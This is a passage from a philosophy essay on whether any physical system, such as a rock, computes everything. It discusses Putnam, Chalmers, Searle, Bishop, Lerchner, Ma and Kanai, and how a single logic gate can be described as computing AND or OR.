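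However, Chalmers then shows that it is easy to satisfy the strong conditionals. Suppose the rock contains a *clock*, a part that reliably runs through a series of different states whatever happens around it. Radioactive decay might provide one. Suppose it also contains a *dial*, a part that can be in any of many positions and stays where it is put, such as a mark scratched on the surface. For the machine with four states, we can assign the combinations of clock and dial like this:

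| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the rock runs through ABAB. If it had been at 2, the rock would have run through CDCD. The clock ticks on reliably in both cases, so every transition is lawful, including those that never occur. If a machine has other states that these rows don't reach, we can add more rows. Anything with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. (Strictly, the clock must never run out, or the states at the last tick would have no successors. Chalmers thinks that most continuous systems probably contain such clocks.)

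So the counterfactual requirement rules out Putnam's original construction, but an almost equally strong result still holds. Chalmers takes this to show that automata without inputs are the wrong kind of thing for describing a mind. Such an automaton consists of one or more fixed sequences of states, each ending in a loop. A wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it would not be thinking, because it could not have gone through a different one.

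### Inputs and outputs

What a machine with inputs does next can depend on which input it receives. A locked turnstile, for example, responds differently to a coin and to a push. A clock ticks the same way whatever we do to it, so a rock with a clock and a dial does not implement a turnstile.

Putnam accepts that his theorem does not extend to machines with inputs and outputs, but he argues that any system with a given relation between inputs and outputs implements *every* automaton with that relation. This would still threaten functionalism, which holds that what goes on inside a creature matters to whether it has a mind. If anything that behaved correctly automatically had the right inner states, functionalism would amount to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

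Chalmers finds the same gap in this argument, since Putnam's mapping covers only the inputs that the system actually receives. But he again closes it, this time with an *input memory*, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a list of everything received so far. He shows that any system with a dial, an input memory and the right relation between inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same relation.

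Chalmers gives an example with two machines. The first outputs zero whatever number we give it. The second works out step by step whether the number is prime, but it also outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever the answer. If we add a dial and an input memory to the first machine, it counts as implementing the second. Suppose we enter 91. At some point the second machine checks whether 7 divides 91, and we can map the first machine's record "91, followed by so many steps without input" to that stage of the calculation. The record changes at every step, and it would have changed differently if we had entered another number, so all the strong conditionals hold, even though the first machine never divides anything. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but thinks that, on this definition, "we are stuck with it".

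By the same reasoning, any two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would implement the same automata, provided that each carried a video camera and a dial. Chalmers adds that the camera and dial may not be necessary. By a theorem of automata theory, any two automata with the same relation between inputs and outputs implement a simpler automaton that also has that relation. If a creature's mind depends only on the simplest automaton that accounts for its behaviour, then two creatures who behave alike have the same mental life. A functionalist who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject that assumption or stop describing minds as finite automata.

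### States with separate parts

The states of a finite automaton are labels without inner structure, which makes it easy to assign them to whatever we like. So Chalmers replaces finite automata with *combinatorial state automata*, whose states are lists of values. A rule determines how the next value of each item depends on the present values and the inputs. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each item, and the regions must affect one another as the rule requires.

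Suppose a machine has two parts, X and Y, each of which is on or off, and at every step each part takes the other's previous value. Let the left half of a rock be X and the right half Y. However we sort the physical states of each half into "on" and "off", the rock implements the machine only if every combination of an "on" state on the left with an "off" state on the right leads to "off" on the left and "on" on the right. What the left half does next would therefore have to depend systematically on the state of the right half, which it doesn't in a rock warming in the sun.

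The input memory no longer helps either, because if each half keeps its own list of inputs, the left half's next state depends on its own list and the new input, but not on what the right half is doing. The requirements also grow quickly with the number of parts. A machine with a hundred on-off parts has about 10³⁰ possible states, and the system would have to respond correctly whichever one it was in.

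The requirement of separate regions is essential. Without it, "X is on" and "Y is on" could each be some arbitrary condition of the whole rock, and the problem with finite automata would return. Chalmers admits that the requirement may be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move stored values around, so no fixed region corresponds to a given value. He suggests treating such a machine as implementing a more complicated automaton that also keeps track of where the values are.

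One kind of false implementation still passes the test. Imagine a system with three parts, each of which records the complete states of all three parts at every step, along with the input. Because every part carries the whole history, we can again map its states to whatever we like. But the records triple in length at each step, and after a hundred steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. The system would soon be larger than the known universe, so Chalmers concludes that no system we could ever meet would pass the test in this way. He still thinks a correct definition should exclude this case, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

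Brown raises a different problem in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*. Because the rule can make each value depend on all the others in any way, a combinatorial state automaton can perform any computation in a single step. It could, for example, go straight from two long numbers to their product, without the intermediate steps we learn at school. Brown therefore denies that these automata are models of computation in the usual sense. This problem doesn't show that the rock computes everything, since the rock still lacks the causal structure. But it suggests that anyone who wants to know which *algorithm* a system follows will need to restrict the rule further. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build on Chalmers's idea with a more exact theory of what happens when we intervene on a system's parts.

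### The robust mapping account

Chalmers set aside the complaint that Putnam's states are arbitrary groupings because he saw no objective way to tell which groupings are arbitrary. *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini's summary of their 2024 book, proposes one. It keeps the idea of a mapping but adds a condition called *physical-computational equivalence*, which requires the physical states to carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the computational states they map onto.

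If we change the machine so that A and C both lead to B, a rock with a clock and a dial is in B at tick 2 whether the dial is at 1 or at 2. But anyone who knows the rock's exact physical state knows where the dial is, and so whether the machine came from A or from C. Being in B doesn't reveal that, so the rock's physical states carry too much information. By contrast, any voltage within a certain range counts as a 1 in a laptop's memory cell, and knowing the exact voltage ordinarily gives us no information about what the cell held before.

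According to Kersten's (2026) review, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini use the equivalence condition against a version of Chalmers's construction. The construction maps states and lawful transitions correctly but fails this condition, so they class it as only a "weak" computational description. A "robust" description also satisfies the condition. In a "strong" description, which fits an ordinary digital computer, an agent can also use the system to compute. They require only a robust description for computing, so a brain can qualify even though nobody uses it as a computer.

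The condition also seems to rule out two cases that Chalmers could not. The lazy machine's input memory contains everything we ever entered, whereas the hard-working machine's state does not. The system with exploding records has the same defect as the lazy machine, on a much larger scale. A possible weakness is that real memory cells may keep faint traces of their past. Whether a laptop passes the test may then depend on how finely we describe its physical states, and the account needs a principled way to choose that level of detail.

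Anderson and Piccinini conclude that many physical systems compute nothing, while Chalmers holds that everything implements at least the trivial automaton with only one state. This difference matters little for the computational theory of mind, because nobody thinks that implementing such an automaton is enough for a mind.

*Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, a commentary on the same book, questions whether we need a general criterion at all. It compares computing with counting. The same thing on a table may be one deck or fifty-two cards, and we choose the concept that suits our purposes without asking which number is the true one. The commentary suggests that we should likewise ask which computational descriptions are most useful to science. This is sensible advice for a scientist choosing a model, but it is less help to someone who thinks that the castaway's pain consists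 in computing. There are fifty-two cards in the deck whether or not anybody counts them, and a theorist of pain needs the computation to be there in the same way. If rocks satisfied the computational description as fully as the castaway's brain does, the description's usefulness to neuroscientists could not explain why only she is in pain.

### Dancing with Pixies

In *Dancing with Pixies*, the philosopher Mark Bishop grants that a rock does not implement a program with inputs, but argues that a computational theory of consciousness still faces a problem. He asks us to suppose that a robot has conscious experiences simply because its computer is running a certain program. Over some period, the robot receives a definite series of inputs. Once those inputs are fixed, the program no longer branches, and the computer goes through a single sequence of states.

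Bishop illustrates this with a machine of Turing's, a wheel that moves to the next of three positions every second unless someone applies a brake. With the brake off, it goes through 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A simple counter can match this sequence if we map its readings 1 and 4 to the first position, 2 and 5 to the second, and 3 and 6 to the third. By Putnam's method, any open system can match the robot's sequence in the same way. If going through that sequence gives the robot its experiences, then every open system has them too, and conscious "pixies" are everywhere. Bishop regards this as absurd and rejects the assumption that running a program could make the robot conscious.

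Douglas Hofstadter objected that we can construct such mappings only after the program has run, when we already know its states. Bishop answers that we could run the robot again with the same inputs. A computationalist would say that the robot has experiences the second time too, even though we know its sequence of states in advance.

Chalmers replies that the counter lacks the robot's counterfactual structure. The robot would have behaved differently if its inputs had been different, but the counter would not. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responds by adapting Chalmers's style of argument. In his example, a robot looks steadily at a red square and reports its colour. Whenever its program reaches a branch, we delete the option it doesn't take. These deletions don't change what the robot does or which states it enters, but by the end the program has no branches left and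 follows one fixed sequence. Bishop finds it incredible that the robot's experience of red would fade or vanish along the way because we removed instructions it never carried out, as would have to happen if the counterfactuals mattered.

In conversation with Bishop, Chalmers objected that the final robot, unlike the subjects of his own thought experiments, is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop answers with a case in which the robot's camera breaks and the memory that holds its images is stuck on a red square. The robot is now insensitive to what is in front of it, but it runs the same program on the same kind of data, so its experience of red should continue, rather like a hallucination.

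This answer is weaker than the deletion argument. The robot with the broken camera still has all its branches, and it would respond differently if the stored image changed. Chalmers makes the same point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brains would still respond if something stimulated the visual cortex. The broken camera case shows that experience can survive being cut off from the world, but not that it can survive losing the branches.

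The deletion argument itself is harder to answer. Chalmers acknowledges that a similar argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin needs a full discussion. One possible reply is that the deletions don't make the robot equivalent to a rock. In the robot without branches, one stored number still helps to produce the next, and the parts of the computer still act on one another. Nothing in the counter corresponds to those parts. A computationalist could therefore concede that unused branches are irrelevant to experience, but insist that the actual causal interactions between the parts are relevant. If Bishop went further and replaced each part with a device that played back a fixed script, the parts would no longer act on one another, which would change what actually happens, not only what would have happened. The drawback of this reply is that implementation would then depend on which events actually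 cause which, and the strong conditionals alone don't settle that.

Even if Bishop's argument succeeds, it threatens computational theories of experience but not computational explanations of capacities such as recognising, reasoning or seeing edges. Having these capacities plausibly involves being able to respond to more than one input. Bishop allows that a machine's ability to recognise whether a string of symbols belongs to some language may depend on what it would have done with other strings. He still defends the argument in *From Maps to Metabolism*, written with Slawomir Nasuto.

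### What remains once rocks are excluded

The replies to Putnam establish that there is a relation between physical systems and abstract machines that is hard to satisfy and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. It is a fact about an object whether its parts affect one another in a given pattern, and whether they would do so under other conditions. Very few objects have the right pattern for any machine complicated enough to be a candidate for a mind. The wall isn't running WordStar, because no mapping could make its molecules respond to one another, or to a keyboard, as the program requires.

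But an object that implements one complex machine may well implement others. *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* separates the question of which systems compute from that of which computation a system performs, and argues that each faces its own kind of triviality. For example, the calculator's circuit has separate parts that respond reliably to every input, so it passes Chalmers's tests as a machine that adds. With the labels swapped, it also passes them as a machine that adds and then adds one more. Chalmers accepts this because each description is objectively true of the circuit, and he even allows that one computer running two programs could have two minds.

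These replies do not show that the right causal pattern is enough for a mind. Chalmers describes his account of implementation as the easy half of the work. Anderson and Piccinini think that the brain does compute, but doubt that computing is all there is to consciousness. Searle can accept these points about rocks and walls and still hold that a causal pattern is a computation only for someone who interprets it.

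## Whether symbols exist only for someone who assigns them

Searle holds that an object runs a program only if somebody treats its states as symbols. On his view, this would hold even if just one object in the universe had a causal structure matching WordStar, so his argument does not depend on the claim that his wall runs it. If he is right, the replies to Putnam don't help the castaway, because her brain would compute nothing until someone interpreted it, however complex its causal organisation.

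### Searle's argument from syntax

Searle gave this argument in 1990 and again in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). "Syntax" here means which symbol is which and how symbols combine, leaving aside what they mean. The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Computing is, by definition, manipulating symbols according to their syntax.
2. No physical feature makes something a symbol, or makes two things the same symbol.
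3. So people assign computation to physical systems and could never discover it there.

Searle takes the first premise from Turing, whose machine prints and erases 0s and 1s. A home computer has no literal 0s and 1s inside, only things we can treat as 0s and 1s, and many other things can be treated that way. Searle cites Block's logic gates made out of cats, mice and cheese, in which a cat strains at its leash and pulls a gate open, and Zenon Pylyshyn's remark that one could train pigeons to peck as a Turing machine. These examples support the second premise, because a 1 can be a voltage, a straining cat or a peck, and these have no physical feature in common that makes them all 1s.

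Defenders of the computational theory usually welcome the variety of materials a computer can be made from, and point out that carburettors can also be brass or steel. Searle replies that a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made from, while a computer only needs states to which we can assign 0s and 1s. He concludes that the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, and so is not even false. The same goes, in his view, for the claim that the brain is an abacus or a book.

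Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, separates this argument from the one about the wall and treats this one as more fundamental. Searle expects a stricter definition of computation to exclude the wall, and in later work he stresses that not just any circuit can serve as an AND gate. But he thinks such a definition only narrows down which objects we can use as computers, and that whether an object is a computer still depends on our using it or regarding it as one.

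The argument also goes further than Searle's better-known Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Searle used the Chinese Room to argue that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and he assumed that computers manipulate symbols. He now denies that they do so independently of an observer.

Searle makes one exception, for the person who consciously does sums. The rules of arithmetic help to explain what that person does, because the person is trying to follow them. A calculator behaves as if it were following the same rules, but its electronics alone cause that behaviour. Searle infers that 0s and 1s have no causal powers of their own, and that we can't explain how a brain works by citing a program. His example is a 1959 study of frog vision, which describes nerve fibres that fire when a sharp edge moves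 into view and stops there. He thinks nobody who understands those fibres would ask which program the frog is running.

This doesn't give Searle a second, independent argument. Endicott (1996) points out in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* that Searle denies causal powers to 0s and 1s because he already thinks they exist only for an observer. The frog example is also weaker than it looks. The fibres fire whatever the shape of the edge or the size of the object. That description leaves out the chemistry that makes them fire, and a cognitive scientist might well say it describes what the fibres compute.

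The exception for people is consistent with Searle's argument, since someone who adds is their own interpreter. But his premises establish only that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol. To exclude unconscious computing in the brain, he also needs to show that only a conscious agent can supply what is missing. Endicott suggests that Searle may be relying on a principle he defends elsewhere, that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious, though Searle never makes the connection explicitly. Even if we accept that principle, it is a criterion for which states are mental and doesn't settle which states compute.

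### What "intrinsic" means

Endicott complains that Searle uses the word "intrinsic" in at least three ways. Searle sometimes means a property that lower-level facts determine, as the motions of molecules determine the temperature of a gas, and sometimes one that we can define in the vocabulary of physics. Most often he means a real property, as opposed to one that a thing has only "as if" or relative to an observer.

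The second premise is plausible if it means that physicists can't define "symbol". Syntax is physical in one sense, since, as Preston notes, waterfowl flew in a V long before anybody had an alphabet, but Searle is asking what makes that shape a letter. The argument's conclusion, that symbols aren't real apart from observers, still doesn't follow. Physicists can't define "kidney" either. Preston argues that biological properties may not reduce to physical ones, yet our organs do their work whether or not anyone treats them as doing it. If every property that physics can't define were observer-relative, much of biology would be too. Searle can't easily accept that, since in 1990 he used the heart's pumping as an example of an intrinsic fact.

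The lack of a physical definition of computation doesn't show that the physical facts leave open what a system computes. According to Endicott, most defenders of the computational theory never expected to define computation in physical terms. They typically hold that it *supervenes* on the physical facts, meaning that two systems can't differ in what they compute unless they also differ physically.

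A state can be a 1 because of its effects on the rest of the machine. The straining cat and the higher voltage move quite different things, but each has the same influence on what the next gate does. Searle could object that pumping, like a carburettor's mixing of fuel with air, is a physical effect, whereas being a 1 is not. There is a real difference, because being a 1 is more abstract than pumping, but a state can have this property without an observer assigning it.

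Physicists rely on such abstractions too. White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, gives the example of a melting ice cube. To explain why it melts, physicists ignore the individual molecules and use large-scale quantities such as temperature and entropy. They choose these quantities partly because they can measure them, and the choice groups together countless arrangements of molecules. Yet the cube melts whether or not anyone makes that choice. White quotes Shalizi and Moore, who mock the idea that an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. An explanation can therefore require particular concepts even though the process it explains would happen without anyone who has them.

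DNA is a harder case for Searle, because it involves something like an arbitrary assignment. A cell processes genetic material three bases at a time, and each triple determines which amino acid the cell adds to a protein. Six triples lead to the amino acid serine, and no position has the same base in all six. White observes that nothing about a triple requires it to go with a particular amino acid. Some accident may have established the pairing, which then persisted because a standard code makes it easier to produce viable variants. Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, uses this case to argue that syntax can be a high-level feature of physical interactions that are not themselves syntactic.

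Searle can reply that this is just chemistry and that "code" is our metaphor. But his second premise was that nothing physical makes two things the same symbol, and here the cell's machinery determines which triples count as the same. If he insists that the triples still aren't symbols because nobody takes them to be symbols, he is using "symbol" to mean something that somebody interprets. He would have to explain why computing must involve symbols in that sense.

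Endicott also describes how we might discover symbols in a brain. People mostly behave rationally and form true beliefs, so a hypothesis about the symbols in someone's brain should make sense of what the person does, and keep doing so in new situations. The person's behavior would be ordinary empirical evidence for or against the hypothesis. Endicott concludes that someone who believes the brain really computes need not be troubled by Searle's arguments, because their key premises need more support.

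### Assignment by the builders

Preston accepts some of these criticisms but thinks Searle is still partly right. He first objects to the word "observer", since watching something rarely gives it a new property. A calculator keeps calculating when nobody is watching it or thinking about it. He thinks its computing depends instead on an assignment its makers once made, pairing electronic states with binary digits, such as no voltage with 0 and some voltage with 1. He calls this *assignment-dependence*.

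Endicott pointed out that some ways of treating a thing are simply correct, such as treating the people at a conference as adults. Preston replies that pairing voltages with digits is different, because the machine's makers could have chosen the opposite pairing and it would not have mattered.

On this view, computers are rather like currency. A piece of paper can be objectively worth a dollar, but only because of what some authority did in the past. If two countries assigned different values to notes of the same design, one piece of paper could be worth a dollar and five pounds at the same time. Similarly, Preston thinks that a laptop is literally a computer, but that this is not a fact of natural science. Chemists and biologists don't suppose that the things they study have their properties because someone assigned labels to their smallest parts.

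This is a better account of laptops than Searle's because it explains how people can be wrong about what a machine computes. Its implications for brains are less clear. Preston requires an assignment because without one we would have no conception of what a device is doing and could not recognise it as computing. That is a condition on our understanding of the device. We can sometimes discover such a scheme, as biologists did when they worked out the genetic code in the 1960s, although nobody had assigned base triplets to amino acids beforehand.

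Preston allows that we may have good reasons to call natural systems computers, but insists that this would extend the concept, and that we should not pretend to have discovered in nature the same activity that goes on in our machines. A computational theorist can agree, because the theory needs the castaway's brain to have whatever property the extended concept picks out, and the brain could have that property without an engineer.

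### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Lerchner tries to explain where symbols come from. He works at Google DeepMind but presents the paper as his own view, not his employer's. The regress described earlier, in which every computation needs a mapmaker, rests on a distinction between two things that usually go together in a digital machine.

*Discretisation* is a physical process, and Lerchner agrees that it happens in the device itself. A transistor, for example, tends to settle at a stable voltage, such as 5 volts, which suppresses the effects of noise. *Alphabetisation* is the assignment of those stable states to a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. Lerchner thinks that physics alone can't make them count as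 the same symbol, and that only an agent can.

The agent also needs concepts for the symbols to express. Someone who has seen many red things can form the concept of red by ignoring their differences and keeping what they have in common. A clustering algorithm, which sorts data into groups that nobody specified in advance, might also find what pictures of red things have in common. Lerchner denies that the result is a concept, because it was not formed from experience of red. An agent that has a concept can assign it a physical token, such as a voltage. The choice of token is arbitrary, so the experience can't be recovered from the token alone.

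Computational theorists of consciousness think that physical processes carry out computations and that the right computations give rise to consciousness. Lerchner puts the stages in a different order:

```
physics  →  consciousness  →  concepts  →  computation
```

He thinks that neural networks need a mapmaker too, because the numbers in an activation vector come from a finite set of digital codes. Analogue devices also need one, in his view. The hands of a clock move continuously, but they show three o'clock only because someone has assigned times to angles.

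His main illustration is a device that steps through a fixed series of stable voltages. Depending on the key used to translate the voltages, the series is a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a stream of stock market prices. If we divide the voltages up differently, it may be noise. He says that nothing about the voltages makes any one of these readings better than the others.

The example shows less than it seems to, because the pattern in the voltages limits how they can be translated by a key that always treats a given voltage in the same way. Suppose the voltages are 3, 4, 3 and 5. One key translates them as the notes C, D, C and E, and another as prices of $30, $40, $30 and $50. The melody and the prices differ in content, but the first and third items are the same in both, as they would be under any consistent key. No such key could produce the tune backwards (E, C, D, C),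 because 3 volts would have to be E the first time and D the second. Chalmers, who thinks that computing is a matter of causal patterns, can agree that nothing in the device makes it about music or money.

The deeper difficulty is that Lerchner identifies the abstract states of a computation with concepts in the mapmaker's mind, such as "red" or "pain". In the mapping accounts of the last section, abstract states did not have to stand for anything. The level-crossing lamp's two states, A and B, just followed each other. If computational states were concepts, computing would require a mind, but a defender of the theory has no reason to accept that they are.

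The case of 2.0 and 2.1 volts doesn't support him either. An engineer can treat the two voltages as one symbol because the next transistor responds to both in practically the same way. If it responded differently, deciding to treat them as one symbol would not make the circuit work.

### Labels, partitions and grain

In June 2026, Ma and Kanai replied that Lerchner's argument treats different kinds of choice as the same. They grant that we are free to read the voltages as a melody or as prices, but deny that everything we do in describing a computing system is free in this way.

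| Choice | Example | Could experiments count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Calling the higher voltage 1 or 0 | No |
| Partition | Deciding where the system ends, which states to distinguish and which interventions to consider | Yes |
| Grain | Deciding how finely to describe the states | Yes, because the system's behaviour settles it once we have a partition and a criterion |

If we call 4 volts 0 instead of 1, we still expect the same voltages from a calculator, so no experiment could show that the label is wrong. An experiment can show that a partition, a way of dividing the calculator's states into groups, is wrong. Suppose someone groups the states by the temperature of the calculator's case and predicts that warming the case a little will change the answer to a sum. If she warms it and the answer stays the same, her partition leaves out the differences that determine the answer.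 Unlike renaming a voltage, which changes nothing in the system, warming the case is an intervention, meaning that she sets part of the system to a chosen value and sees what changes.

Under the swapped labels it is false that the calculator adds, so one might object that labels can be wrong too. But if we rename the function along with the labels, every prediction about voltages comes out as before. Renaming can't fix a bad partition, because if the partition treats 4 volts and 7 volts as a single state, the description leaves out a difference that affects what the calculator does next.

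Ma and Kanai mention several ways of choosing a grain from the system's own behaviour. One uses *effective information*. We set the system to each of its possible states equally often and measure how much, on average, we can learn about that state from the next one. For example, suppose a memory cell can be at 0, 4.9, 5.0 or 5.1 volts. At each step, a cell at 0 stays there, and a cell at a higher voltage moves at random to one of the three higher voltages, possibly the same one.

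If we distinguish all four voltages, it takes 2 bits to identify the one we chose. If the next voltage is 0, we know which one it was. The other three quarters of the time, three possibilities remain, so the average uncertainty left over is ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits. We therefore learn about 0.81 bits from the next state. If we distinguish only "low" and "high", low always leads to low and high to high, so we learn a full bit. By this measure the coarser description is better. It groups the same voltages that an engineer would treat as one symbol, but the grouping is based on how the cell behaves.

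The comparison also depends on how often we choose each state. With four voltages we set the cell high three quarters of the time, and with two states half the time. If we set it high half the time in both cases, both descriptions yield 1 bit, and the coarser one is simpler but no longer more informative. Ma and Kanai concede that theorists have to choose a criterion and that nothing in the system determines the partition. They claim only that the grain is a fact about the system once these choices are made, and that evidence has to constrain those choices.

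They also compare systems that behave the same outwardly. A Hopfield network is a neural network whose nodes influence one another until the network settles into one of several stored patterns. If we disturb one node, the network either corrects the change or, if the change is large enough, moves to a different pattern. A lookup table could list the same outputs for the same inputs, but disturbing it would not trigger such a correction, because its entries don't affect one another. Renaming the nodes or the entries doesn't change this difference between the two systems.

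Ma and Kanai require this kind of mutual influence only of candidates for consciousness. They don't regard the Hopfield network as a plausible candidate, since it lacks other features that theories of consciousness treat as necessary. A lookup table may fail their test and still compute something. They conclude that a standard chatbot built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, fails their requirement from one session to the next, however complex its processing within a session. Its activations are short-lived, and whatever persists is usually in the stored text of the conversation, an external memory or the network's weights. If they are right, the chatbot lacks a certain kind of organisation, but it doesn't follow that it computes only relative to an observer.

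### Whether choosing the states takes an observer

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto argue that somebody has to decide what counts as a state, where the system ends and which physical changes correspond to steps in the computation. Experiments can constrain these choices, they argue, but the physical facts alone don't settle them.

They think natural selection doesn't settle which computation a mechanism performs either. They accept that an organism's evolutionary history narrows down the reasonable descriptions and excludes the trivial ones. But selection favours mechanisms for what they do for the organism, and a mechanism with a single evolved role can still fit several incompatible computational descriptions, just as one logic gate can count as AND or as OR.

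Bishop and Nasuto also describe a chess program connected to a strip of coloured lamps in an art installation. The piece on each square of the board determines the colour of a corresponding lamp. They think that, apart from human practices, there is no fact about what the program is doing. This seems right if the question is whether it is playing chess or lighting a gallery, because people's use of the program settles what the numbers in its memory are for. But the program goes through the same steps in both cases, and changing one of those numbers would have the same effects on later ones.

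Every science has to draw boundaries. Two meteorologists may disagree about exactly where a hurricane ends, but the wind is the same wherever they draw the line. Having to choose a description shows that the description depends on us, but Bishop and Nasuto also have to show that the thing it describes depends on us.

In their direct reply to Kanai, they nearly concede that it doesn't. They agree that the voltages in a machine constrain one another whatever anybody calls them. But they object that "the right causal organisation" is a type, which physically different systems can share. Types are abstract, they say, so a mapmaker still has to determine which systems belong to this type.

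This objection is too broad, because it would also apply to hurricanes, which are a type even though no two consist of the same air. Bishop and Nasuto think that consciousness depends on a self-maintaining metabolism, which many different organisms have. If belonging to a type required a mapmaker, the castaway would not have a metabolism until somebody classified her. Bishop and Nasuto could answer that a metabolism is the physical process itself, whereas a causal pattern leaves out too much of the process to produce consciousness. That may be true, but it would be an objection to the claim that computing is enough for consciousness and would not show that computing needs an observer.

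The dispute therefore depends mainly on Searle's first premise, and on what "symbol" means in it. If a symbol is something that somebody takes to be one, his conclusion follows. But Turing's definition doesn't establish the premise in that sense, because it describes an abstract machine and doesn't specify what makes a physical state count as one of the machine's symbols. A symbol could instead be a kind of state whose instances all get the same response from the parts of a system, as the six triples for serine do in a cell. Computing may well consist in manipulating symbols in this second sense, but then we could discover computing in a brain. Searle needs the first sense, and he doesn't show that a brain could compute only in that sense.

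This helps Fodor less than it helps Chalmers, because Fodor's sentences in the head also have to be about things without anyone to read them. Even if parts of a brain respond in the same way to several patterns of firing, that alone doesn't make any of those patterns about pizza.

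## How one device can compute several functions, and whether content decides between them

Excluding rocks leaves systems such as calculators, and perhaps brains, whose parts affect one another as some computation requires. Many of these systems satisfy the requirements for several computations at once. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) discuss cases in which a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and no fact settles which. If the castaway's brain is like this, it is unclear how her pain could consist in one computation rather than another. Some philosophers think that what a system's states are about determines which function it computes.

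### A gate with two voltages

Engineers build computers out of small circuits called logic gates. An AND gate outputs "true" only if both its inputs are true, and an OR gate outputs "true" if at least one of its inputs is true. In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) discusses Mark Sprevak's example of a gate that outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are 5 volts.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 volts means true (AND) | If 0 volts means true (OR) |
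|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | T, T → T | F, F → F |

AND and OR are *duals*, which means that swapping true and false throughout turns each into the other. A few functions are their own duals. NOT is one, because swapping the labels leaves its rule unchanged, so a NOT gate computes NOT whichever voltage means true. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, point out that such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows, from 4 of the 16 functions with two inputs to one in 65,536 of those with five. These figures show that the problem isn't confined to tiny circuits, but they don't show how often it arises in brains, which presumably don't compute functions picked at random.

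The same ambiguity arises with numbers as well as with true and false. Suppose a box takes in 1 and 2 and puts out 3. If each number x in the box stands for 2ˣ, the inputs are 2 and 4 and the output is 8, so the box multiplies. A slide rule works like this. Its user adds two lengths and reads off a product, because the scales are logarithmic. Fresco and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a locust neuron that helps the insect escape approaching objects, since we can describe the neuron's cell body as either adding or multiplying. They think a scientist who prefers one description needs evidence from outside the cell body, such as evidence about neighbouring structures.

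### A gate with three voltage ranges

*The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir 2022) describes a gate that distinguishes low voltages (0–3), medium ones (4–6) and high ones (7–10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe the gate using only the digits 0 and 1, we have to assign the same digit to two of the three ranges. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so a table of the gate's behavior needs only six rows.

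| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 (AND) | If medium and high count as 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Both groupings work because the input digits always determine the output digit. We couldn't group low with high. Two low inputs give a low output, but a low and a high input give a medium one, so the same pair of input digits would sometimes give one output digit and sometimes the other. The gate therefore limits how we can group its states, but it allows more than one grouping.

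With the two-voltage gate, "the output is 5 volts only if both inputs are" and "the output is 0 volts if either input is" state the same fact. With the three-range gate, the two descriptions state different facts. On the AND description, the output is high exactly when both inputs are high, and on the OR description, it is low exactly when both inputs are low. A gate could have one property without the other. Shagrir describes a gate whose output is high when both inputs are high, low when either is low, and medium otherwise. That gate computes AND under both groupings, but two medium inputs count as 0 and 0 when medium is grouped with low, and as 1 and 1 when it is grouped with high.

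Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish *functional* indeterminacy, about how to group physical states, from *interpretative* indeterminacy, about what the grouped states stand for. The two kinds are easy to confuse when the functions are AND and OR, because these are duals, meaning that swapping true and false turns one into the other. So they use a gate with three ranges of physical states, which computes OR under one grouping and "exactly one input is true" under another. No swap of true and false turns one of these functions into the other. They regard Putnam's argument about rocks as the extreme case of functional indeterminacy, where nothing limits how we group the states.

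This can also happen in larger circuits. A simple adder consists of an AND gate and an "exactly one" gate. Given 1 and 1, it outputs 1 and 0, which is two in binary. If we build it from suitable three-range gates, the other grouping makes both gates OR gates, which output 1 and 1. Shagrir argues that one could build a circuit with any number of gates this way, though it would be expensive.

The three-range gate is a harder case for anyone who relies on how a mechanism groups its own states to settle what it computes. They can treat AND and OR as two names for what the two-voltage gate does, since that gate distinguishes 5 volts from 0 volts and the rest is labelling. But the three-range gate responds differently to each of its three ranges, so by the same standard it has three digits and is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate. For it to have two digits, something outside the gate has to determine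 which ranges count as the same digit.

### Content as the deciding factor

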